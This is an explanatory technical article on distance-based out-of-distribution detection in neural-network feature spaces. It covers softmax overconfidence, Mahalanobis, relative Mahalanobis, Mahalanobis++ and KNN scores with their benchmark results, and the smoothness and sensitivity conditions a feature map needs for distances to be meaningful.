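# Distance-based out-of-distribution detection in learned feature spaces and the role of feature-map smoothness

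## What is an out-of-distribution input, and why look for it in feature space?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained model does not come from the source that supplied the training data. Inputs from that source are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). The task matters particularly for classifiers, because a standard classifier assigns every input a label from a fixed list, even when none of the labels applies. A detector works alongside the classifier and scores how unfamiliar each input is. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the input or passes it to a person. Distance-based detectors compute this score from the distance between the input and the training data, usually measured between their representations in a neural network.

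*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering about forty detection methods, calls a distribution OOD when nearly all of its probability falls where the training distribution has almost none. A photograph of a car is OOD for a classifier of animals, but under the benchmark's convention a blurred photograph of a dog is not. Although it looks unlike the training pictures, its correct label is still one the classifier can assign.

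### One classifier and one unfamiliar image

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A network trained on it outputs one of these ten labels even when given a photograph of a house number, for which none of them is right.

It does so in two stages. The feature map, $h$, turns the 3,072 numbers that make up the image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) into a shorter vector of features, 512 of them in the widely used ResNet-18 network. The last layer then computes a score for each class $k$, called a logit: $f_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$, with weights $w_k$ and offset $b_k$ fixed during training. Finally the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one,

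$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}},$$

and the largest of these is the network's confidence.

The last layer can only separate classes with flat boundaries, so training pushes the feature map to bring images of the same class together. The features of the 5,000 training frogs tend to gather in one region, and their average is the class centroid for frogs. Some methods use a learned point instead of the average. A distance-based detector measures how far the house number's features are from the nearest centroid, using either straight-line distance or a refinement such as the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the spread of the data into account.

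### What softmax confidence measures

Rejecting images on which the classifier has low confidence can miss out-of-distribution inputs, because the last layer computes confidence from the features' position relative to the boundary between classes. With two classes, the confidence in the first is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m = f_1 - f_2$ is zero on the boundary and grows in proportion to the distance from it. At $m = 2$ the confidence is 88%, at $m = 4$ it is 98%, and at $m = 8$ it is 99.97%. The formula doesn't include the positions of the training examples. Features can therefore move any distance parallel to the boundary without changing the confidence, and moving them straight away from the boundary raises it even as they get farther from every training example. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, give this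 as the reason ordinary classifiers lack distance awareness, the property that uncertainty grows with an input's distance from the training data.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this failure occurs in a large class of networks, those built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and computes a linear function plus a constant on each. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. Within that region every logit changes along a straight line, so the gap between the logit with the largest slope and the others grows without limit, and the confidence tends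 to 100%. The proof covers almost every starting input and requires only that no two classes share the same linear weights within a region.

The theorem does not apply directly to real images, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and no image can lie infinitely far away. Hein and colleagues tried the construction on trained networks anyway. For their CIFAR-10 network, multiplying random noise by a median factor of 8.1 was enough to produce 99.9% confidence, and when they projected the results back into the permitted pixel range, 99.9% of them still had confidence above 95%. The problem was milder with ordinary photographs. Mean confidence was 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80% on house numbers, and 76% on CIFAR-100, even though the CIFAR-100 photographs are much closer in kind to the training data than the house numbers.

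Not every classifier behaves this way. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose logits are sums of terms that decay with squared distance from the training points. Far from the data, every logit approaches zero, so the softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability close to $1/K$.

### Why not compare pixels?

Measuring distance from the data directly between images, without a network, works poorly because pixel distance does not reliably reflect what the images show. Brightening every value in a frog photograph by 0.1 moves the image a distance of $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$. Changing every value in a 10-by-10 patch by 0.3 may be enough to alter what the picture shows, but it moves the image only $0.3 \times \sqrt{300} \approx 5.2$, less than the slight brightening does.

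Liu and colleagues make the same point about language. A useful distance between two sentences reflects how much their meanings differ, which the number of edits needed to turn one into the other measures poorly. They also note that Gaussian processes, a classical method whose uncertainty does rise with distance from the training points, tend to generalise poorly on high-dimensional inputs because the usual distance functions cannot adapt to the structure of the data. A trained feature map can provide a distance that does adapt, because it has already learned to place an image of a frog and a brighter version of that image close together.

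A feature map trained for classification can, however, discard information needed to detect OOD inputs. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a toy problem in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. Inputs have two coordinates, both normally distributed around zero, and the label is the sign of the first, apart from occasional noise. A classifier can therefore ignore the second coordinate and still achieve the best possible accuracy. But if its feature map drops that coordinate, the input (1, 1000) is placed among the ordinary examples, even though it is far from all of them in input space. This input should be flagged if the second coordinate is a patient's blood test result, but not if it is the irrelevant temperature on a distant planet, and the training data cannot determine which case applies. Mapping OOD inputs to the same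 features as ID inputs is called feature collapse, and distances computed from those features cannot separate the two.

### Counting the errors

Accuracy is a bad measure of a detector because if one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the AUROC instead (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unfamiliar than a random ID input, so random scoring gives 0.5 on average and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose four ID images score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three OOD images score 4, 5 and 7. The OOD images scoring 4 and 5 each score higher than three ID images, and the one scoring 7 scores higher than all four. The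 OOD image therefore has the higher score in 10 of the 12 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

A working system needs a threshold. The second common measure, the false positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With 20 ID images, that threshold lets 19 through; if 4 out of 10 OOD images also get through, the false positive rate is 40%. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines the rate this way. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their false positive rate is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Swapping the classes does not change the AUROC.

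A detector can do fairly well on one of these measures and poorly on the other. Hein and colleagues used softmax confidence to separate CIFAR-10 images from house numbers and obtained an AUROC of 0.85. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the same detector also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

Confidence is still a serious baseline, and later methods have had trouble beating it consistently. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a digit classifier had a mean confidence of 91% on pure random noise, so the number can't be taken at face value. But OOD inputs usually scored lower than ID inputs, so confidence still helped to tell them apart. The 2017 paper just mentioned introduced ODIN, which widens the gap between ID and OOD softmax scores, and reported a cut in the false positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3%. When Zhang and colleagues ran both methods under a common protocol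 on CIFAR-10, plain confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.88 against ODIN's 0.83 on OOD images similar to CIFAR-10 and 0.91 against 0.88 on dissimilar ones.

### Near and far OOD, and the usual datasets

Most experiments take one public dataset as ID and another as OOD. A few recur constantly.

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Greyscale handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing |
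| FashionMNIST | Greyscale pictures of clothing, in the same format as MNIST |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of the same size and number, spread over 100 classes |
| SVHN | Colour crops of house numbers from street photographs |
| ImageNet | Larger photographs; the standard version has 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images |

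The difficulty of the test depends largely on the pair of datasets. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, uses "near OOD" for images that differ from the training set only in meaning, such as new classes of object in the same style of photograph. Far OOD images also differ visibly in style or domain. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, is far. Near OOD is usually harder to detect, and methods that help with far OOD may not help with it. When Hein and colleagues trained a network to have low confidence on noise, its mean confidence fell from 80% to 26% on SVHN but stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100.

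The boundary between near and far is imprecise. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues could not sort datasets by meaning, so they sorted them by how hard they were to detect. On CIFAR-100, where they sorted by meaning, softmax confidence did slightly better on the near group (0.80) than on the far group (0.78). Measures of nearness also differ. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) uses the probability that a classifier confuses OOD images with an ID class, and by that measure CIFAR-10 against SVHN is borderline. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) uses distances in the features of CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, and puts SVHN in a middle group.

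Some CIFAR-100 classes also overlap with CIFAR-10 classes. For example, CIFAR-100 contains pickup trucks and CIFAR-10 contains trucks, so a detector that accepts a pickup truck as in-distribution is arguably correct. *Out-distribution training confers robustness to deep neural networks* (2018) drops five of CIFAR-100's broad categories for this reason, but many comparisons keep them.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

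A classifier can be unsure about an image because the image is unfamiliar or because it is ambiguous. Uncertainty from lack of knowledge is called epistemic, and uncertainty from chance is called aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary settles the second. A scrawl halfway between a 3 and an 8 causes aleatoric uncertainty, while a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles causes epistemic uncertainty.

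In feature space, an ambiguous digit should land between two centroids, and an OOD image should land far from all of them. However, distance to the nearest centroid increases in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart, as van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge of their own detector.

More data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, contrary to the usual textbook description. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two locations. All the training data comes from the first, where labels are fair coin flips. At the second, a hidden bit determines the label. No amount of data from the first location reveals anything about the hidden bit, but a single example from the second reveals it completely. OOD inputs are often like the second location. For example, another million CIFAR-10 photographs would not teach a network to read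 house numbers. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and argue that the two terms cover too many distinct quantities to be coherent. They also call it misleading to claim, as is common, that only epistemic uncertainty rises away from the training data. For detection, it is safer to treat distance as a measure of unfamiliarity without assuming which kind of uncertainty it represents.

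### Deep ensembles, the usual comparison

Most new detectors are compared with deep ensembles, a method for estimating uncertainty that Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. The method trains several networks, five by default, on the same data from different random starting weights, and averages their probabilities. The networks should give similar predictions on familiar inputs but may generalise differently to unfamiliar ones, in which case the average is less confident than the individual predictions.

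In the 2020 experiments of van Amersfoort and colleagues, a single softmax network separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.906. An ensemble of five networks reached 0.933 and one of fifteen reached 0.942, with memory and computation growing in proportion to the number of networks. The method depends on disagreement between the members, which does not always occur. On "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, every member drew nearly the same diagonal line between the classes, and the ensemble was confident almost everywhere away from that line. Young proves more generally that, under one idealised form of training, disagreement shrinks to zero while the epistemic uncertainty it is supposed to estimate does not change.

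Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still call ensembles the gold standard, but they also place several distance-based methods in the top tier for OOD detection. These methods need only one network and one forward pass.

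## How does distance to class centroids become a detector?

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) turned class centroids into a detector that works with any trained softmax classifier. The detector is post hoc, so fitting it leaves the network's weights unchanged, and it takes one pass over the training set. Most later centroid detectors are variations on this one.

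### From centroids to a score

The pass over the training set produces a feature vector $h(x_i)$ for each image $x_i$ with label $y_i$. Averaging these vectors within class $c$, which has $N_c$ images, gives the class centroid:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h(x_i).$$

The deviations of all $N$ training images from their own centroids then go into a single covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(h(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(h(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^\top.$$

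This matrix records how widely features spread around their centroids in each direction. The score of a new image is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centroid:

$$d^2(x)=\min_c\,\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

The inverse matrix rescales each deviation by the usual spread in its direction, so a deviation counts for more where training features hardly vary.

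Setting the threshold takes only held-out ID images, and the usual choice accepts 95% of them.

All classes share one covariance matrix, partly because each class has too little data to estimate its own. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and a covariance matrix estimated from 500 points in 512 dimensions has no inverse. Even the shared matrix often has no inverse, according to *Igeood* (2022), so implementations use a pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse gives no weight to directions in which the training features never vary, so the detector misses an OOD image that deviates only in those directions.

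### A worked example

Suppose there are two features and two classes, with centroids (0, 0) and (4, 0). The shared covariance matrix is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.25, so features spread with a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. Point A is at (0, 2) and point B at (2, 0). Both lie at Euclidean distance 2 from the nearest centroid, but their Mahalanobis distances differ:

$$d(A)=\sqrt{\tfrac{0^2}{4}+\tfrac{2^2}{0.25}}=4,\qquad d(B)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2^2}{4}+\tfrac{0^2}{0.25}}=1.$$

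If each class follows a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, the probability that a member lies more than $t$ from its own centroid is $e^{-t^2/2}$, which is 5% at $t\approx 2.45$. With that threshold, the detector flags A and accepts B.

Softmax confidence ranks the two points in the opposite order. If the classes are equally common, the gap between the logits is half the difference between the squared distances to the two centroids. A's squared distances are 16 and 20, so the gap is 2 and the confidence is 88%. B is equally far from both centroids, so its confidence is 50%. Moving A up to (0, 20) would increase its Mahalanobis distance from 4 to 40 but leave its confidence at 88%.

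### Why assume Gaussian features?

Lee and colleagues justify the score by a link between the softmax classifier and Gaussian distributions. If each class is Gaussian with its own mean and a shared covariance, then the log odds between two classes are

$$\log\frac{P(1\mid h)}{P(2\mid h)}=(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top\Sigma^{-1}h+\text{constant}.$$

This is linear in the features, like the difference between two logits. The term $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, which grows with distance in every direction, is the same for both classes, so it cancels. The Mahalanobis score keeps that term, so it changes when A moves upwards.

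However, although Gaussian features with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, a softmax classifier can also work well on features with some other distribution. Lee and colleagues claim only that the features might be Gaussian, and support this by classifying test images according to the nearest centroid in Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, this was about as accurate as the softmax layer. This suggests that the centroids are in sensible places, but it is weak evidence about the outer edges of each class, where the detector has to set its threshold. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) later ran a formal normality test on trained features, and every class failed it.

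### The perturbation, the extra layers and the tuning

The strongest results in the 2018 paper depend on two additions to the basic score. One is a small change to the image before scoring. Each pixel moves by an amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction brings the features closer to the nearest centroid:

$$\hat{x}=x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x d^2(x)\big).$$

Computing the gradient takes a backward pass through the network for every image. Lee and colleagues justify the step with experiments showing that it can push ID and OOD scores further apart.

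The other addition is to score the image at several depths in the network. Lee and colleagues average each block's output to one number per channel, then compute centroids, a covariance matrix and a distance separately for each block. The final score is a weighted sum of these distances, with weights from a logistic regression trained to separate ID from OOD validation images. Early layers retain details of the input that the last layer may have lost, and on some OOD datasets they gave better scores than the final features.

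For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the additions made a large difference:

| Score | SVHN images caught when accepting 95% of ID | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32% | 0.90 |
| ODIN | 87% | 0.97 |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 55% | 0.94 |
| With perturbation | 92% | 0.98 |
| With several layers | 91% | 0.98 |
| With both | 96% | 0.99 |

The usual objection is that Lee and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ and the layer weights using validation images from the same OOD dataset on which they then tested the detector. Someone deploying a detector does not normally know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive, so they cannot tune it this way.

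They anticipated the objection and repeated the tuning with adversarial images (ID images altered slightly to mislead the classifier) instead of OOD images. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the share of SVHN images caught fell from 92% to 42%. On LSUN, a dataset of scene photographs, it fell from 91% to 57%. Softmax confidence caught only about 20% of the images in either dataset, so the detector still beat this baseline, but much of its originally reported performance had depended on seeing the test distribution in advance. The drop was smaller for networks trained on CIFAR-10, from 96% to 76% on SVHN and almost nothing on LSUN.

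Combining layers performed worse in later tests. *RankOOD* (2025) lists its AUROC on near-OOD images as 0.60 for CIFAR-10 and 0.46, worse than chance, for CIFAR-100. The single-layer Mahalanobis score reached 0.84 and 0.59, and softmax confidence did better than both, at 0.88 and 0.80. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) notes that researchers have since switched to using only the final features, as all the variants below do.

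### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Even with final features, plain Mahalanobis distance is weak on near OOD images, as the 0.59 for CIFAR-100 shows. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, traced the weakness to the way the score adds up evidence. Along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, which are directions in which the features vary without correlation, the squared distance to a centroid is a simple sum:

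$$d^2=\sum_j \frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j},$$

where $l_j$ is the deviation in direction $j$ and $\lambda_j$ is the usual variance there. For Gaussian ID features every term averages 1. With 512 features the total therefore averages 512, and its standard deviation is 32. An OOD image that deviates by five standard deviations in one direction, and is ordinary in the rest, adds only 24 to the expected total. That is less than the normal variation among ID images.

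Ren and colleagues found this pattern in a classifier trained on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 images differed from ID images in the 120 directions with the largest variance but looked like them in all the others. Those other directions contributed a large part of the sum and masked the difference.

Their remedy is to fit another Gaussian to all the training features without regard to class, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and subtract the distance to it:

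$$d^2_{\text{rel}}(x)=\min_c\Big[(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)-(h-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0)\Big].$$

Up to a constant and a scale factor, this compares how probable the features are under the best-fitting class with how probable they are under the training set as a whole. In directions that do not distinguish the classes, the two Gaussians nearly coincide, so their terms cancel. In a simulation with one informative direction and many uninformative ones, the change raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 1.

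On real data the gains were smaller but still useful. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.81, just above softmax confidence at 0.80. On a genomics benchmark it rose from 0.53 to 0.69, compared with 0.67 for softmax confidence. The relative score was also steadier during training. As the genomics network's test accuracy improved from 82% to 86%, the plain score's AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.53, while the relative score's AUROC rose and then levelled off.

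The relative score's advantage depends on the features. With features from the pretrained language model BERT, it raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.92 on requests to a dialogue system. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the task, both scores reached an AUROC of 0.98. They suspect that fine-tuning removes many of the features that do not separate the classes, which leaves little for the subtraction to correct.

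Cancelling those directions can remove the evidence that an input is OOD, as the worked example shows. If the two classes are equally common, the full training set has mean (2, 0), horizontal variance 8 and vertical variance 0.25. Point A then scores $16-16.5=-0.5$ and point B scores $1-0=1$, so the relative score ranks B as more unfamiliar, as softmax confidence does. Both centroids have the same height, so the subtraction removes the vertical deviation that made A unusual. The relative score therefore suits OOD inputs that differ from the training data in the features that separate the classes, but it can miss inputs that differ in other features.

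### Normalising the features

Mahalanobis distance works very well on some ImageNet networks and badly on others of similar accuracy. Müller and Hein traced this difference to the length of the feature vector. If features were Gaussian, then in hundreds of dimensions every vector in a class would have almost the same length, close to $\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)+\|\mu_c\|^2}$. In SwinV2-B, an image transformer, the lengths varied far more than this, both within classes and between them. Long vectors tended to get large distances and short ones small distances, whether the image was ID or OOD. For example, plain black images often produce weak activations and short feature vectors, so the detector can classify them as ID.

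For example, suppose two class centroids lie at (10, 0) and (0, 10), with a standard deviation of 3 in every direction. An ID image with features (20, 0) lies in exactly the same direction as its centroid but has a Mahalanobis distance of 3.3. An OOD image with features (1, 1) lies midway between the two class directions and has a distance of only 3.0, so a detector using this distance would rank the OOD image as more in-distribution than the ID one.

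Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

$$\hat{h}(x)=\frac{h(x)}{\|h(x)\|_2}.$$

The centroids, the covariance matrix and the test scores use the normalised vectors. After normalisation, the ID image in the example is exactly at its centroid, (1, 0), while the OOD image is at (0.71, 0.71), well away from both centroids.

On SwinV2-B, this change cut the false positive rate from 58% to 31% on NINCO, a set of OOD images for ImageNet from which its creators removed ID images by hand. Across 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets, the average rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the networks improved. Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with simple synthetic images. A detector failed a test if it accepted at least 10% of the images. On three networks, the plain score failed 5, 10 and 14 of the tests, and the normalised score failed none.

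Two of the three exceptions are transformers trained with augreg, a recipe that combines data augmentation and regularisation. Their feature lengths already roughly matched the Gaussian model's predictions. On the larger of the two, normalisation raised the false positive rate from 21.0% to 23.9%. This supports the explanation, because normalisation did not help where the feature lengths already roughly fit the model.

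*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) adds the variance of an image's distances across classes to the normalised score, because this variance tends to be higher for ID images. Kim and Yoon report that it had the best averages among the methods they tested on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### Dropping the Gaussian assumption

Sun and colleagues had taken a different route after their normality test. Their detector has no centroids or covariance matrix. It normalises the features, stores those of the training images, and scores a new image by the Euclidean distance to its $k$-th nearest stored neighbour:

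$$r_k(x)=\big\|\hat{h}(x)-\hat{h}_{(k)}\big\|_2.$$

The method, usually called KNN, works as a density estimate: the smaller the distance $r_k$ to the $k$-th neighbour, the higher the estimated density of training points around the input. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on $r_k$ matches the rule that rejects inputs by their estimated probability of being ID, provided that OOD features are spread evenly over the region where ID features are rare. Real OOD data need not be spread that way, so the proof does not guarantee good detection in practice.

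The method requires choosing $k$, and Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. It also requires storing training features, but a random 1% of ImageNet worked as well as the full set.

On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, KNN had an average false positive rate of 29% over five OOD datasets, against 38% for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the datasets, including SVHN (9% against 28%), but did very badly on LSUN and on the scene collection Places. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the gap was much larger, at 55% for KNN against 87% for Mahalanobis distance. KNN also beat softmax confidence, which accepted 67% of OOD images there.

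KNN also normalises its features, which the plain Mahalanobis score does not, so these gains can't be credited to dropping the Gaussian assumption alone. Sun and colleagues found normalisation essential. Without it, KNN's false positive rate rose by 61 percentage points on an ImageNet network trained contrastively, meaning it was trained to bring features of the same class together and push others apart. On a contrastively trained ResNet-50, Müller and Hein found that plain Mahalanobis distance accepted 96% of OOD images and KNN 47%. Mahalanobis++, which adds only normalisation, accepted 45%, so normalisation was enough to close the gap with KNN.

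Normalisation probably explains much of the difference between KNN and plain Mahalanobis distance, but how a method fits its Gaussians may matter too. Sun and colleagues also compared KNN with SSD+, a Mahalanobis method that, according to Müller and Hein, normalises its features as well. On a contrastively trained ImageNet network, KNN still accepted fewer OOD images than SSD+ (38% against 63%).

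### Where the scores stand now

Müller and Hein's comparison also shows how much the ranking depends on the network. The table gives false positive rates in percent, averaged over five OOD datasets for ImageNet. GEN computes a score from the entropy of the softmax probabilities. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an input's features lie outside the subspace that training features mostly occupy.

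| Score | Average of 44 networks | SwinV2-B | ViT-L (augreg) | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 (contrastive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7 | 43.4 | 40.2 | 72.0 | 54.0 |
| GEN | 43.6 | 31.8 | 30.7 | 65.4 | 53.5 |
| ViM | 41.9 | 35.7 | 23.6 | 53.1 | 72.0 |
| KNN | 48.9 | 40.0 | 50.6 | 67.8 | 47.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 41.6 | 21.0 | 49.5 | 95.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 | 36.9 | 25.2 | 62.5 | 90.2 |
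| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9 | 26.7 | 23.9 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

On average, Mahalanobis++ does much better than the confidence-based scores, and it is the best method tested on 30 of the 44 networks. Plain Mahalanobis distance is the best score in the table for the augreg transformer and the ordinary ResNet-50, but the worst for the contrastive ResNet-50. KNN makes no assumption about the shape of the classes, yet it does worse than softmax confidence on the augreg transformer.

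These networks differ in architecture, size and training data, so the table does not isolate what causes the changes. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, avoided these differences by running 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. The type of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of detector and network accounted for another 21%, far more than the choice of detector or network alone. The detector with the best average rank, SCALE, rescales activations before computing a score from the logits, and its results varied widely with the training method. For networks trained with strong regularisation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend KNN, relative Mahalanobis distance and a few other geometric or statistical scores as more stable. They did not test Mahalanobis++.

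In their results, softmax confidence distinguished correctly classified ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of 0.91, but only 0.68 when the ID images were misclassified. For KNN distance, the two figures were 0.89 and 0.84. A distance-based detector is therefore less likely to flag a difficult but familiar image as unfamiliar. Confidence is much better at detecting the classifier's errors on ID images, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.63 for KNN distance.

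The size of the problem also affects which score works best. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores, Mahalanobis++ was best in 34% of the ImageNet comparisons and plain Mahalanobis distance in 6%. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and similar datasets, normalisation usually improved Mahalanobis distance but rarely made it one of the best scores. For convolutional networks on near OOD images, scores computed from the logits usually performed best. Scores based on class prototypes or on distance to the decision boundary became more competitive as the OOD images grew less similar to the training set.

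Even the best current scores miss most of the hardest out-of-distribution images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show something outside its 1,000 classes and were included through labelling errors. Of 21 detectors tested on eight supervised networks, a normalised Mahalanobis score, plain or relative, had the lowest false positive rate on six of the networks. The lowest rate on any network was still 64%, and the lowest on a ResNet-50 was 80%. On NINCO, by contrast, Mahalanobis++ accepted only 17% of the out-of-distribution images with one of the stronger networks.

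Networks trained on images paired with text did somewhat better on the 655 images when the detector also had a list of names for likely unknown objects. With names generated by a language model, the best of these networks accepted 51% of the images as in-distribution. With the true names of the OOD objects, eight such networks accepted 14% on average. Their features could separate most of the images, but only when the detector was given the right names.

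Features may be much less informative in other fields. *MOOD* (2026) tests post hoc detectors on networks that predict material properties. Across 264 settings, every unsupervised detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. Supervised probes averaged only 0.54, which suggests that the features contained little information that any distance-based detector could use.

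## What must a feature map do for its distances to mean anything?

A detector that measures distances in feature space can only use differences that the feature map preserves. If the map sends a house number and a frog to the same point, no centroid or covariance matrix can separate them. If it greatly stretches the difference between two similar frogs, the detector may flag one of them as unfamiliar. The map therefore needs limits on how much it stretches and shrinks distances.

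### Stretching and shrinking

Let $d(x,x')$ be the distance between two inputs, for example the straight-line distance between their pixel values. The Lipschitz constant of a feature map $h$ is the largest factor by which it stretches any such distance. A map with a Lipschitz constant of 2 at most doubles the distance between two inputs.

The Jacobian $J(x)$ describes stretching near a single input. It is the matrix of derivatives of every feature with respect to every input value, and for a small step $\epsilon$,

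$$h(x+\epsilon)\approx h(x)+J(x)\,\epsilon.$$

The largest singular value of the feature map's Jacobian at a point is the largest factor by which the map scales the length of a small step from that point, and the smallest singular value is the smallest such factor. For example, $h(x_1,x_2)=(2x_1,\,0.5x_2)$ doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, so its Jacobian has singular values 2 and 0.5 everywhere.

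Checking the Jacobian at every input can bound how much a map stretches distances, but not how much it shrinks the distance between inputs that are far apart. If the Jacobian's largest singular value never exceeds 2, the map can at most double any distance, because each small step along the straight path between two inputs at most doubles in length. However, the map $h(t)=(\cos t,\sin t)$ winds a line around a circle without shortening any small step, and it still sends $t=0$ and $t=2\pi$ to the same point.

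Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, state both requirements as one condition on all pairs of inputs:

$$K_L\,d(x,x')\;\le\;\|h(x)-h(x')\|\;\le\;K_U\,d(x,x'),\qquad 0<K_L\le K_U.$$

The right-hand inequality is smoothness and the left-hand one is sensitivity. A map that satisfies both is bi-Lipschitz.

### What each bound guarantees

Suppose $K_L=0.5$ and $K_U=2$, and a detector flags any input whose features are more than 3 away from those of a particular training example. An input within 1.5 of that example has features at most $2\times1.5=3$ away, so the detector always accepts it. An input more than 6 away has features more than $0.5\times6=3$ away, so the detector always flags it.

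For input distances between 1.5 and 6, the outcome depends on the map. With the map $(2x_1,\,0.5x_2)$ and a training example at the origin, the input (1.6, 0) has features 3.2 away from the example's, so the detector flags it. The input (0, 5.9) is more than three times as far from the example, but its features are only 2.95 away, so the detector accepts it.

Removing either bound removes one of the guarantees:

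| Bounds that hold | Input within 1.5 | Between 1.5 and 6 | Beyond 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Accepted | Either | Flagged |
| Upper only | Accepted | Either | Either |
| Lower only | Either | Either | Flagged |

The lower bound, sensitivity, limits misses. Without it, the map could be $(2x_1,\,0)$, which gives the input (0, 1000) the same features as the training example. The upper bound, smoothness, limits false alarms. Without it, the map could be $(20x_1,\,0.5x_2)$, which puts the features of (0.2, 0) at a distance of 4 from those of the training example and causes a false alarm.

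Smoothness alone does not prevent feature collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give the extreme example of a constant function, which satisfies every upper bound but maps all inputs to the same point. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation*, a 2024 paper on deterministic uncertainty methods, goes further and claims that a smaller Lipschitz constant increases collapse, because a function of Gaussian inputs concentrates more tightly around its mean as its Lipschitz constant falls. But the ratio $K_U/K_L$ matters, not the absolute size of the constant. Dividing every feature by ten divides the constant by ten and packs the features more tightly, but leaves the order of all the distances unchanged. In the example, the ratio is 4, so the distance at which flagging becomes certain is four times the distance up to which acceptance is certain, whatever the threshold.

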